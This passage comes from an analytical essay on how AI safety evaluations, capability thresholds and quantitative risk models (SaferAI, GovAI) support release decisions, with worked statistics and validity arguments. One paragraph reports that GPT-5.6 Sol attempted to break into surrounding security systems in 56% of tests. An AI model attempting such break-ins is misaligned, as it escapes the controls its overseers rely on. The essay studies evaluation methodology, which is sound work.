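| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

The number of clean trials needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator starts at even odds that a model is unsafe, and thinks that releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one. She needs the odds that the model is unsafe to fall 100-fold, which takes 915 clean trials for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but more than 92,000 for 1 in 10,000.

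Kaur compared these figures with eight widely used test sets, the largest of which has 2,100 items. Most are big enough to detect a 1% rate by the 5% standard, but none is big enough to detect a 0.1% rate. At that lower rate, a model has a 59% chance of getting through a popular set of 520 prompts without a harmful output. Kaur concludes that clean results are good evidence about common harms, but that people are wrong to cite them as evidence about rare ones. Kaur doesn't claim that help with weapons is that rare, because nobody has good figures for it.

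The numbers in the table also hold only if the trials are independent, and real test sets often contain many versions of the same task. If 300 trials consist of 12 tasks in 25 versions each, even a correlation of 0.1 between versions makes them only about as informative as 88 independent trials, and the upper bound rises from 1% to more than 3%. The bound also applies only to tasks like those in the test. Without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean result puts no limit on the rate after release, since the harm might come almost entirely from requests that the test hardly covers.

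Testers can learn more from fewer trials if they know how good they are at finding the ability. Kaur recommends a positive control, which is a reference model known to have the ability. Suppose, for illustration, that skilled testers succeed in 90% of their campaigns against such a model and in 10% against an acceptable one. A single failed campaign against a new model then cuts the odds that it is dangerous ninefold. If the testers instead succeed in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, a failure cuts the odds by only a third. Kaur says that laboratories often have suitable reference models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. A campaign counts as one trial even if it includes a hundred prompts, because the tester chooses each prompt based on the last response.

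### How developers have applied their thresholds

As it stood in May 2025, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to apply stricter protections to any model that had reached a capability threshold or that the company had not yet shown to be "sufficiently far below" one. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific or technical education to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

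Claude 3.7 Sonnet was far enough below this line. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company couldn't say the same of Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 did clearly better on some proxy tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic therefore released it under the stricter protections, but kept the option of removing them later.

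The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes an Anthropic test in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another also had a version of Claude without safeguards. According to *Claude 4*, a primer on the model, the internet group scored 25% on average and the Opus 4 group 63%, each ±13 points. The ratio was 2.53, a little below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8.

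With groups this small, a ratio of 2.53 could easily be wrong. Across those ranges, the ratio could be as low as 1.3 (averages of 38% and 50%) or as high as 6.3 (12% and 76%). The trial couldn't show whether the model was above or below the threshold, let alone that it was far below.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, asked whether Anthropic's evaluations supported its decision. Anthropic's rule required only that the evaluations leave Opus 4's safety unproven, not that they show it was dangerous, and the acquisition trial at least seems to have met that standard. But poor tests also leave safety unproven. A company whose tests were bad enough would have to add safeguards to every new model, and outsiders would learn nothing from those safeguards.

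OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a "High" model before releasing it, and those of a "Critical" model while still developing it. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company strengthened its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached High in biology. The following month, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, before it had proof that the model had reached that level.

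GPT-6 Astra is a rare case in which a company first couldn't rule out a level and then decided that the model had reached it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a broad goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" on 18 August, and OpenAI designated Astra as Critical on 1 September.

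OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known security flaws. OpenAI worried that the answers had been in the model's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

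The expert tests are much closer to the definition of Critical than any benchmark score, because in them Astra did what the first condition describes. OpenAI still had to generalize from a browser and an operating system to "many" critical systems, but that is a much smaller inference than one from a set of puzzles.

After this finding, OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was unable to do harm, so its case for release depended on safeguards and on Astra's behaviour. In one test of behaviour, OpenAI gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into the surrounding security systems instead of solving them. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted a break-in in 56% of tests and Astra in none. This is another clean result, so the strength of the evidence depends on the number of independent tests. If there were thirty, it would still be plausible that Astra's true rate of attempts was nearly 10%.

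OpenAI warned that the safeguards may interrupt ordinary users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

According to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the policy the company adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1, a threshold concerning known chemical and biological weapons. It did so well on many of the tests that they could no longer measure its ability, and Anthropic relied partly on judgement when it concluded that catastrophic risk remained low.

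In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic nevertheless judged that it had not crossed CB-2, the threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both findings could be correct, because a model below the threshold can still save a skilled team a lot of work, even if it doesn't enable them to invent a new weapon.

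### Lower bounds without upper bounds

The main objection to inability arguments is that a test can't show what a model is unable to do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability but no reliable upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to know when they have seen its best performance. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the flaws of one type in the original test. With a better harness, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

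If testers had run the original test ten times as often, they would have measured the 5% more precisely but still missed the 71%. The statistical bound accounts for chance variation under one elicitation method, but not for differences between methods.

For misuse, though, a developer only needs to know that attackers won't get more from a model than the testers did, not the most that anyone could ever get. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle. Testers can have advantages such as fine-tuning and access to versions of the model without safety training. They can probably outdo an amateur but may not outdo a nation state with its own secret data and specialists. They lose most of their advantages if someone steals the model or the developer releases it for download. Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations are extremely likely to miss important threats or underestimate models'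 abilities.

The reply is weaker for AI systems that act on their own. Such a system could use an ability that no human had managed to draw out of it, so testers would need to do more than outdo human attackers.

Goemans and colleagues rely on conservative thresholds to cover what testers miss, but it's hard to know how conservative to be. Suppose a developer in the GPT-4 Turbo case had been worried about a score of 50% and had set its threshold at 10%. The model's 5% would still have passed, despite the fivefold margin. To choose a margin, a developer needs evidence about how far scores rise with better elicitation, and it has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Companies have been vague about how much risk they accept. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against practices from industries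 such as aviation and nuclear power, and the totals ranged from 8% to 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining the level of risk it would tolerate.

Retesting offers some further protection. A developer can test a model again when a better harness appears. If the score has risen, the developer can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. During development, companies also look for weaker abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous abilities may follow before the next test, or that both may appear at once, for instance because a new elicitation method improves them together.

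They recommend much more conservative thresholds, and want a developer whose model crosses one to stop development until it has a principled case for safety. So they accept that high scores should trigger precautions and reject only the claim that low scores rule out danger. That claim still seems reasonable, but only when the attackers are amateurs, the developer keeps control of the model, and the score is far below a threshold that the testers set in advance. A model like Astra is far from meeting those conditions. The official's model may be too, and if so, she can use this view to decide that safeguards are required, but not to decide how strong they should be or whether they would be worthwhile.

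## The view that scores can be converted into quantified risk

To decide how strong the safeguards should be, the official needs to know roughly how much harm they would prevent. Suppose strict safeguards would cost legitimate users $40 million a year in lost work. They wouldn't be worth it if the model would otherwise add $1 million a year to losses from cyber-attacks, but they would be well worth it if it would add $1 billion. Calling the risk "significant" doesn't help her choose, because the word fits both cases.

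Some researchers therefore build risk models, which break a harm into parts, put a number on each part and combine the numbers into an estimate of the total. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has developed one of the most detailed methods. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which applies this method, argues that companies that only compare test scores with thresholds can't tell how much their safeguards reduce risk or whether those safeguards are enough.

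Regulators can also use numerical risk estimates to set limits. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of American aviation rules, under which failures that would prevent safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. A regulator couldn't enforce a similar limit for AI without a way to estimate the risk.

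Another argument for quantifying risk is that it helps people find where they disagree. Two experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous only because they differ on how many criminals would use it. If both put a number on each part of the problem, they can find that difference and look for evidence about it. Numbers also make it easier for other people to notice errors. A prediction of "significantly" more damage is hard to refute, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise and the damage stays level, something in the risk model probably needs correcting.

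SaferAI hopes that risk assessment for AI will develop as it did for nuclear power. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of the probability of reactor accidents. Critics attacked its figures, and the commission withdrew part of its support in 1979. But the study had found that small failures contributed more to the danger than the dramatic ones engineers had concentrated on, and later that year a stuck valve helped cause the accident at Three Mile Island. The comparison with AI is limited because engineers can test thousands of valves, and valves don't adapt to safety improvements.

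### From an attack scenario to a range of losses

SaferAI's method has six steps. The first is to choose scenarios, each of which combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. Cyber-attacks had 560 possible combinations. SaferAI dropped those that were unrealistic, nearly identical to others or unlikely to benefit from AI, and kept nine. In one, a gang of about ten experienced criminals attacks companies with 75 to 250 employees. The gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the company's data, encrypts the originals and demands a ransom of about $100,000.

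The second step is to split the risk into four factors:

expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success

The split separates the ways AI could make things worse. AI might attract new criminals, let existing ones attack more often, make each attack more likely to work, or lead to bigger ransoms.

SaferAI then divides the probability of success into stages, such as getting into a network and moving between the machines inside it, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attacker has to succeed at every stage, so the overall probability is the product of the probabilities for each one, given success at the stage before. Small improvements therefore compound. In an attack with ten stages, raising the attacker's chance at each stage from 80% to 85% raises the chance that the whole attack succeeds from 11%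 to 20%.

Researchers must judge how finely to divide an attack. Experts find narrow questions easier to answer, but a researcher who lists specific routes into a network will miss some that an expert would have allowed for when answering a broader question.

In the third step, the researchers estimate every factor for the baseline without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and reports from security companies. An expert then reviews the estimates. The data is poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often keep quiet. To test whether the review catches mistakes, SaferAI secretly changed three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one reviewer, and he might have missed smaller errors.

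The fourth step is to choose risk indicators, measurable quantities that give evidence about the factors. SaferAI considered two dozen cyber benchmarks, chose Cybench and BountyBench, and linked each factor to one of them. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them. BountyBench has 40 real security flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

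The method represents an AI model by the hardest task it can solve and assumes that it can solve all the easier ones. If the official's 40% came from Cybench, the method would treat her model as able to solve the sixteen easiest tasks, even if it had solved a different sixteen. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, an ability that matters a great deal in the scenarios involving fraudulent emails.

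The fifth step is the mapping, in which experts answer questions such as "If this is the hardest task that an AI model can solve, how likely is a gang with full access to the model to succeed at this stage?" They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. They then discuss their answers and estimate again. For the ransomware scenario, which had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, each expert had to give up to 50 sets of estimates per round.

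The last step combines the experts' answers in a Bayesian network, a diagram that shows which quantities depend on which and gives each one a probability distribution. Here, the benchmark scores affect the factors, and the factors determine the loss. A computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions, calculates the loss, and repeats this many times. The results form a probability distribution of possible losses.

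This gives a different answer from simply multiplying everyone's best guesses. When people give a best guess, they tend to name the most likely value, which can be well below the average if very high values are possible. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution whose mean is

(a + 4m + b) / 6

where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If the damage from an attack could be anything from $2 million to $60 million and is most likely to be $10 million, the mean is $17 million.

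### How far experts agree about the mapping

The test score affects the estimate only in the fifth step, so the result depends heavily on that step. SaferAI first tried the step in a small pilot. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked cybersecurity experts about one stage of an attack on a large American company. At this stage, a criminal group has tricked an employee with a deceptive email and must create malware and get it running. Professional forecasters had put the chance of success without AI at 25%.

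For each of five Cybench tasks, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if that task were the hardest its AI model could solve. Of twenty people invited, eleven accepted and seven answered every question. The researchers discarded the answers of two experts who had misunderstood what they were estimating. The experts worked in two separate panels, and their final estimates were as follows.

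| Fastest human team's time on the hardest task the AI model can solve | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 28–29% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–45% | 27–28% |
| 2 hours 3 minutes | 32–45% | 30% |
| 4 hours 4 minutes | 55–60% | 33% |
| 5 hours 30 minutes | 70–75% | 38% |

From these answers, Murray and colleagues concluded that AI models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to 30–35%, and that a model able to solve the hardest tasks would raise it to 40–65%. The second range is based on answers from five people, three in group A and two in group B.

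Group A thought many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that could solve hard tasks would help them a lot. Group B thought the tasks were isolated puzzles, whereas making real malware means dealing with many connected problems at once. It also thought few criminals would know how to use an AI model well. Everyone had the same information about what the model could do, but they disagreed about how much it would matter. Murray and colleagues conclude that building more capture-the-flag tasks won't settle this disagreement, and recommend tests closer to the real activity.

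The five answers aren't independent either, because each group discussed every task before the next. One expert's estimate for the easiest task fell from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the expert may have given in to the others. The experts also seem to have found the questions hard. Among the three members of group A who answered throughout, the average estimate fell from 42% to 39% between the second and third tasks, although the AI model had become more capable.

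The later ransomware study used nine of the 43 experts SaferAI approached. Their estimates varied much more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for probabilities, and the variation in quantities grew as the tasks got harder. Some of this is unsurprising, since a probability can't go above 100%. But one expert gave a figure that was a third of the baseline, and another gave the same answer at every level of difficulty.

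SaferAI also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's average, as they arguably should if they take their colleagues seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for one expert and 0.08 for another, so it would be unwise to rely on the experts' stated ranges to measure how wrong they might be.

The process takes weeks or months, and SaferAI used human experts for only one of the nine scenarios. For the other eight, it asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. On the ransomware scenario, which had both kinds of estimate, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower than the human experts'.

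Errors like that multiply, because three of the four factors are quantities. If all three were 70% too low, the total would be 97% too low. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth, but an official who received only one estimate would not know how much it depended on who had supplied it.

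### What the risk models have estimated

The nine scenarios range from amateurs who redirect invoice payments to intelligence agencies that steal state secrets. SaferAI compared the baseline with two levels of AI ability. The first was the best available in late 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve 55% of Cybench and OpenAI's o3 could solve 12.5% of BountyBench. The second was a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

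At the 2025 level, AI increased the expected loss in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateurs' invoice fraud. The simulated experts thought that existing models already helped with writing personal emails and researching their recipients. A model that could solve every task raised the estimates considerably further. No single factor explained the increases across all nine scenarios, and the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important.

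In the other two scenarios, espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies, the expected loss fell. The simulated experts predicted that 2025 models would slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical uncertainty ranges than the baseline had, which cut off the highest values and lowered the average. Part of the apparent fall in risk therefore comes from the width and shape of those ranges.

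SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures and suggests using them to compare risks instead. That is sensible, but the same problem can also distort the comparisons, because it affects some scenarios more than others.

The method also gives the same risk estimate to every AI model that can solve all the benchmark tasks, even if some are more capable than others. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so using the method today would probably require harder benchmarks and new expert estimates.

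*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes a simpler risk model for biological weapons. Its inputs are historical cases, expert judgement and reference classes, which are groups of similar past events whose frequency gives a starting estimate. The model starts from two hypothetical studies. In one, AI raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza. In the other, AI also helps significantly with the practical side of an attack.

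Given those results, GovAI estimates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6%. It equates this increase to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage. These figures imply that such an epidemic would kill around two million people, so the death estimate depends as much on the severity of the epidemic as on the help from AI. Subject experts and forecasters who reviewed the work reached similar median estimates, but all forecasts were highly uncertain.

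GovAI starts from an uplift trial, such as Anthropic's test of weapon-acquisition plans. The trial measures how much an AI model helps people, so experts don't have to guess this from a benchmark score, as they had to in the Cybench pilot. They still have to guess how many people would want to carry out an attack, and how often someone who can make a virus would manage to start an epidemic with it.

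### Which input matters most

An invented example shows what such a calculation could do for the official. Suppose criminals make 100 attempts a year at a certain kind of attack, succeed 2% of the time and cause $10 million of damage with each success. Experts consider the model's 40% score and estimate that criminals who used it would succeed 5% of the time. The added expected loss from releasing the model is

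100 × (5% − 2%) × $10 million = $30 million a year

which comes from three more successful attacks. However, the experts say that the true success rate with the model could be anywhere from 2% to 12%. At 2% the model adds nothing, and at 12% it adds $100 million. The other inputs are uncertain too, and the official can vary them one at a time to see how much each matters.

| Input | Best guess | Plausible range | Added loss across that range |
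|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate with the model | 5% | 2% to 12% | $0 to $100 million |
| Attempts a year | 100 | 50 to 200 | $15 million to $60 million |
| Damage per success | $10 million | $5 million to $20 million | $15 million to $60 million |
| Success rate without the model | 2% | 1% to 3% | $20 million to $40 million |

The success rate with the model matters most by a wide margin, and it is the only input that depends on the test score. Better crime statistics would improve the other three inputs, but they wouldn't improve the total much until somebody narrowed the range for the success rate.

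The official can also use the calculation to identify what she needs to find out. If the safeguards cost $40 million a year and would prevent all the added damage, they are worthwhile when criminals using the model would succeed more than 6% of the time. She and her advisers can then argue about whether the success rate is above or below 6%, which is still difficult but much more specific than whether the model is "dangerous" in general. If the safeguards would stop only half of the added attacks, the threshold rises to 10%.

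The answer depends on simple assumptions, including that the number of attempts stays constant. If the model attracted enough new attackers to double the attempts to 200, the added loss would be $80 million instead of $30 million.

Rare disasters could matter even more. Suppose one success in a hundred causes $5 billion of damage and the rest cause $10 million each. The average damage per success is then about $60 million, and the added loss rises to about $180 million. SaferAI acknowledges that its method probably underestimates total risk in such cases and recommends modeling extreme events separately.

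### Asking experts for the total

Critics of the method question the need for benchmarks. The official could instead let experts examine everything the AI model can do and ask them how much damage they expect in a year. The experts would have much more information than two benchmark scores. They could also account for effects the risk model omits, such as more criminals attempting an attack once it becomes profitable, or companies spending more on security as their losses grow. SaferAI's risk models treat the number of attackers as independent of the chance of success and assume that defences don't change.

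SaferAI's researchers reply that experts find narrow questions easier to answer and agree on them more readily. An expert estimating the total must imagine a whole scenario, and different experts may imagine different ones without realising it. A single total also doesn't show where the risk comes from, so it is little use to a company deciding which part of its network to protect first.

The critics dispute that expert agreement on narrow questions is an advantage. If experts agree on each one but disagree about the total risk, they must disagree about how the parts fit together. SaferAI decides how to combine the parts when it designs the risk model, so the result doesn't reflect that disagreement, even though no one has resolved it.

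This seems right to me as a criticism of the totals, but not of the whole exercise.

Narrow questions don't prevent misunderstandings, since two experts in the pilot misread a question about a single stage of a single attack. But if groups A and B had given only a figure for annual damage, nobody would have learned why they disagreed.

SaferAI's researchers concede that the errors from combining the parts might outweigh the benefit of asking narrower questions. They haven't compared the two approaches but would like to use both and adjust the detailed risk models where the totals differ. Until someone does that, the official would be wise to ask for both figures and to be suspicious if they are far apart.

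### Separating chance from ignorance

A single probability can also hide how little evidence supports it. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes using two numbers from evidence theory, a branch of mathematics. **Belief** measures how strongly the evidence supports a claim, and **plausibility** is one minus the strength of the evidence against it.

Lohn, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, and one has a star while the other two are blank. Only one side definitely has a star, so your belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so the plausibility is 4/6. If you had to name a probability, you might say 1/3, because one in three of the sides you have seen has a star. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 exists only because you haven't seen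 the remaining three sides, and it would close if you did.

An expert can express the same thing with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that something will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Lohn points out that very different states of knowledge can lead to the same probability. An expert who knows a lot about the risk might answer (0.25, 0.75, 0), while one who knows almost nothing might answer (0.001, 0.003, 0.996). Both would give a probability of 25%, because in each case the evidence against is three times as strong as the evidence for.

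Suppose the official asks her advisers whether criminals using the model would succeed more than 6% of the time, and they answer (0.2, 0.3, 0.5). The belief is 0.2 and the plausibility is 0.7. A probability of 40% would have suggested a fairly close call, but the three numbers show that half of the uncertainty is ignorance. More testing might reduce that ignorance, which could be a good reason to delay the release for a few weeks.

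If she has to decide today, though, she can't tell from the three numbers whether to act on the 0.2 or the 0.7. She would need a further rule, such as requiring safeguards whenever serious harm is plausible enough. And the numbers still come from experts, who may be no better at judging their own ignorance than at judging probabilities.

Lohn is mainly concerned with catastrophes that have never happened. He thinks ordinary probability is often suitable for cyber intrusions, because they are common enough for people to collect statistics. That supports SaferAI's choice to start with cyber-attacks, but the statistics describe attacks in general. There are no statistics yet on the effect of a particular benchmark score on an attack's success, and the uncertainty about that effect probably comes more from ignorance than from chance.

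### Checking the estimates against real attacks

The best test of a risk model would be to compare its predictions with what happens. In the official's example, this would require counting both attempted and successful attacks before and after the AI model's release, using the same definitions throughout. It would also require knowing which attackers had used the AI model, how much damage each attack did and how much defences had changed over the same period.

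With good records, she could find evidence of a rise in the success rate quite quickly. If criminals still succeeded 2% of the time, there would be only about a 5% chance of five or more successes in 100 attempts. A year with few successes would be less informative, because even if the rate had risen to 5%, there would be about a 12% chance of two or fewer successes in 100 attempts.

In practice the records are too poor for this. Companies can report only the attacks they detect, and ransom payments vary a lot from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI. A tenfold increase in damage would be obvious, but a 20% increase could easily go unnoticed. If damage stayed level, the risk model might still be right about attackers and wrong only in assuming that defences wouldn't improve.

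SaferAI hasn't yet checked its risk models against incident data, and nobody else seems to have tested a mapping from benchmark scores to losses in this way. So far it has compared estimates with one another. In one test, the simulated experts gave estimates within 3.6 percentage points of each other whether they saw an AI model's Cybench result or its BountyBench result. Such agreement doesn't show that the estimates are accurate.

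For biological weapons, waiting for data would hardly help. Fifty years without an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would be only about 1.3 times as likely at an annual probability of 0.1% as at 0.6%. Researchers will have to test the parts of GovAI's estimate separately, starting with how much AI helps people in a laboratory.

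## The view that each inference needs its own stated and tested assumptions

The experts in the Cybench pilot disagreed about how much an AI model helps criminals, and averaging their answers would only hide that disagreement. Some researchers would instead have evaluators write a validity argument, which lists each inference between the score and the risk, the assumptions it needs and the evidence for each assumption. The evaluators would then claim only what the evidence supports.

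Psychologists and educational testers developed the approach for a similar problem. They want to know about intelligence or competence, but they see only answers to test questions.

### Validity belongs to a use of the scores

Scores on a school arithmetic test may be a good basis for deciding which pupils need help with fractions but a poor basis for deciding who would make a good engineer. Validity is therefore a property of a particular interpretation or use of the scores, rather than of the test itself.

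In 1955 the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl tied constructs, which are traits such as intelligence that nobody can observe directly, to networks of testable predictions about other traits and about behaviour. Samuel Messick later treated validity as a judgement about what scores mean and how people use them, based on many kinds of evidence, including the consequences of that use. In a 2013 paper, Michael Kane described how to make such a judgement. The tester first states the proposed interpretation or use as a series of inferences with their assumptions, and then checks whether the assumptions hold. Kane compared the inferences to the spans of a bridge, because the argument fails if any one of them fails.

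### From a measurement to a conclusion

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, apply Kane's approach to machine-learning benchmarks. They write the general form of an inference from a benchmark as

M(F) ∧ A → I

The measured performance M(F) of a set of models F, together with a set of assumptions A, implies the desired conclusion I. The assumptions therefore serve the same purpose as a bridge law when physicists derive one theory from another.

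Evaluators first state the conclusion they want to draw and how broadly it should apply. They then list the conditions under which it would follow from the scores, and collect evidence for and against each condition. Finally, they narrow the conclusion to fit the evidence and repeat the process if necessary.

A broad conclusion usually depends on several smaller inferences. Freiesleben and Zezulka discuss five kinds, each with its own conditions.

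| Inference | What it concludes | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model would do as well on new items from the same source | The items are independent of the model, randomly sampled and numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would do as well on other relevant benchmarks | Results hold up across related problems and data, and one scoring rule is informative about others |
| Conceptualization | It would do as well at the task that the benchmarks represent | The problems capture the essentials of the task, the data covers the relevant cases and the scoring rule reflects success |
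| Predictability | No model could do much better than the best one tested | The models are varied enough, the dataset is large enough and researchers measured the relevant features |
| Decision | Someone should act on the score in a certain way | The decision rule reflects costs and benefits, treats groups fairly and has no harmful wider effects |

These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so weaker ones may do for a particular purpose.

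One of Freiesleben and Zezulka's case studies is ImageNet, a benchmark in which computer-vision systems sort photographs into 1,000 categories. When other researchers rebuilt the test with new photographs collected in the same way, the systems did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are decent evidence about which system is better, but much weaker evidence about how often a system will be right elsewhere. If the same is true of cyber benchmarks, the official can be fairly confident that a new model is better at hacking than the last one, but can't estimate the number of attacks from the ranking alone.

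Their other case study resembles an inability argument. In 2017, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes such as school grades for teenagers in a survey of American families. On a scale where 0 is no better than guessing the average and 1 is perfect, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Freiesleben and Zezulka accept only that predictions will probably be poor with the data that researchers usually have. The survey covered only 4,242 families, with 12,942 pieces of information about them, and interviewers later found influences that it had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside her immediate family. The teams' failures therefore don't show that nobody could predict these outcomes with better data, just as a model's failures don't show that nobody could get it to succeed with a better harness.

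### The procedure applied to the official's 40%

The official wants to conclude that releasing the model would cause few additional attacks. Some invented results illustrate how much of that conclusion the procedure would support.

The model solved 40 of 100 tasks. If the tasks were a random sample, its success rate on similar new tasks would probably be between 30% and 50%. However, solutions to 25 of the tasks were online before the developer trained the model. The model solved 19 of those 25 but only 21 (28%) of the other 75, so the plausible range for new tasks is about 18% to 38%.

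Next she looks at a second benchmark, made from security flaws in real software, on which the model scores 12%. The model beats its predecessor on both benchmarks, but its success rate on the first doesn't carry over to the second. She also asks a security specialist whether the two benchmarks cover what an attack involves. The specialist replies that no task requires the model to deceive an employee or avoid detection.

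She has to add elicitation as a condition herself, because Freiesleben and Zezulka's list doesn't include it. Elicitation matters little for a system that labels photographs but a great deal for a model that does better with better tools. The testers used a single harness and didn't try to improve it.

She can conclude only that, with that harness and no human help, the model solves between 18% and 38% of new puzzles like these, does worse on real software and is better at both than its predecessor. She can't yet conclude anything about the number of attacks. More testing would help most with the weakest parts of the argument, which are the reliance on a single harness and the lack of any trial in which people used the model against a defended network. Another thousand puzzles would help less, because they would mainly improve the part that is already strongest.

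### When two sound studies do not make a chain

If the official commissions such a trial, she will want to combine its results with the benchmark's. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, warns that two well-supported inferences don't automatically make a well-supported chain. He writes this as

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁)

Warr means that an inference has enough support for its intended use, and C₂ ∘ C₁ is the argument consisting of inference C₁ followed by inference C₂.

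His examples come from legal research. Suppose a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos written by a product that searches for its own sources. Both findings could be true and the reviewed memos could still be unreliable. The product might overlook an important case in 20% of memos, and the lawyers wouldn't notice because nothing in the memo shows that a case is missing.

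In a similar case with real products, companies advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues, whom Reynolds cites, later found that tools from two of these companies hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

Reynolds recommends comparing the end of one inference with the start of the next on five points: the system tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period. Any mismatch needs its own evidence. In the imagined case, the benchmark tested a model that didn't search for anything, and the lawyers' study counted only one kind of defect.

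Two studies can match on all five points and still give the wrong answer when combined. To illustrate Reynolds's second example with invented numbers, suppose two systems each write 200 memos. The weaker system produces 90 defective drafts, mostly with fake citations, and reviewers catch 88. The stronger system produces 10, mostly with missing cases, and reviewers catch 2. Overall, reviewers catch 90% of the defective drafts. Someone who applied that rate to each system would expect 9 defective memos from the weaker system and 1 from the stronger to get past review, but the actual numbers are 2 and 8.

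The same mistake is easy to make with cyber-attacks. One study might find that models with higher scores write more working malware, and another that security software blocks 90% of AI-written malware. If the software mostly blocks crude malware from weaker models, multiplying the two results will understate the danger from the strongest models.

Reynolds also describes an invented law firm that tests an AI product directly. The firm takes 200 past requests of each of two kinds and counts the memos that are still defective after lawyers review them. It will accept a defect rate of up to 3%. For questions about whether a termination clause is enforceable, 1 of 200 final memos is defective, which meets the firm's standard. For questions about how much notice an employee should get, 18 of 200 are defective. The evidence supports using the product, with review, for the first kind of question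 only. This conclusion doesn't depend on the underlying model's benchmark score. Because the firm tested only one product, it hasn't learned whether higher scores go with fewer defects.

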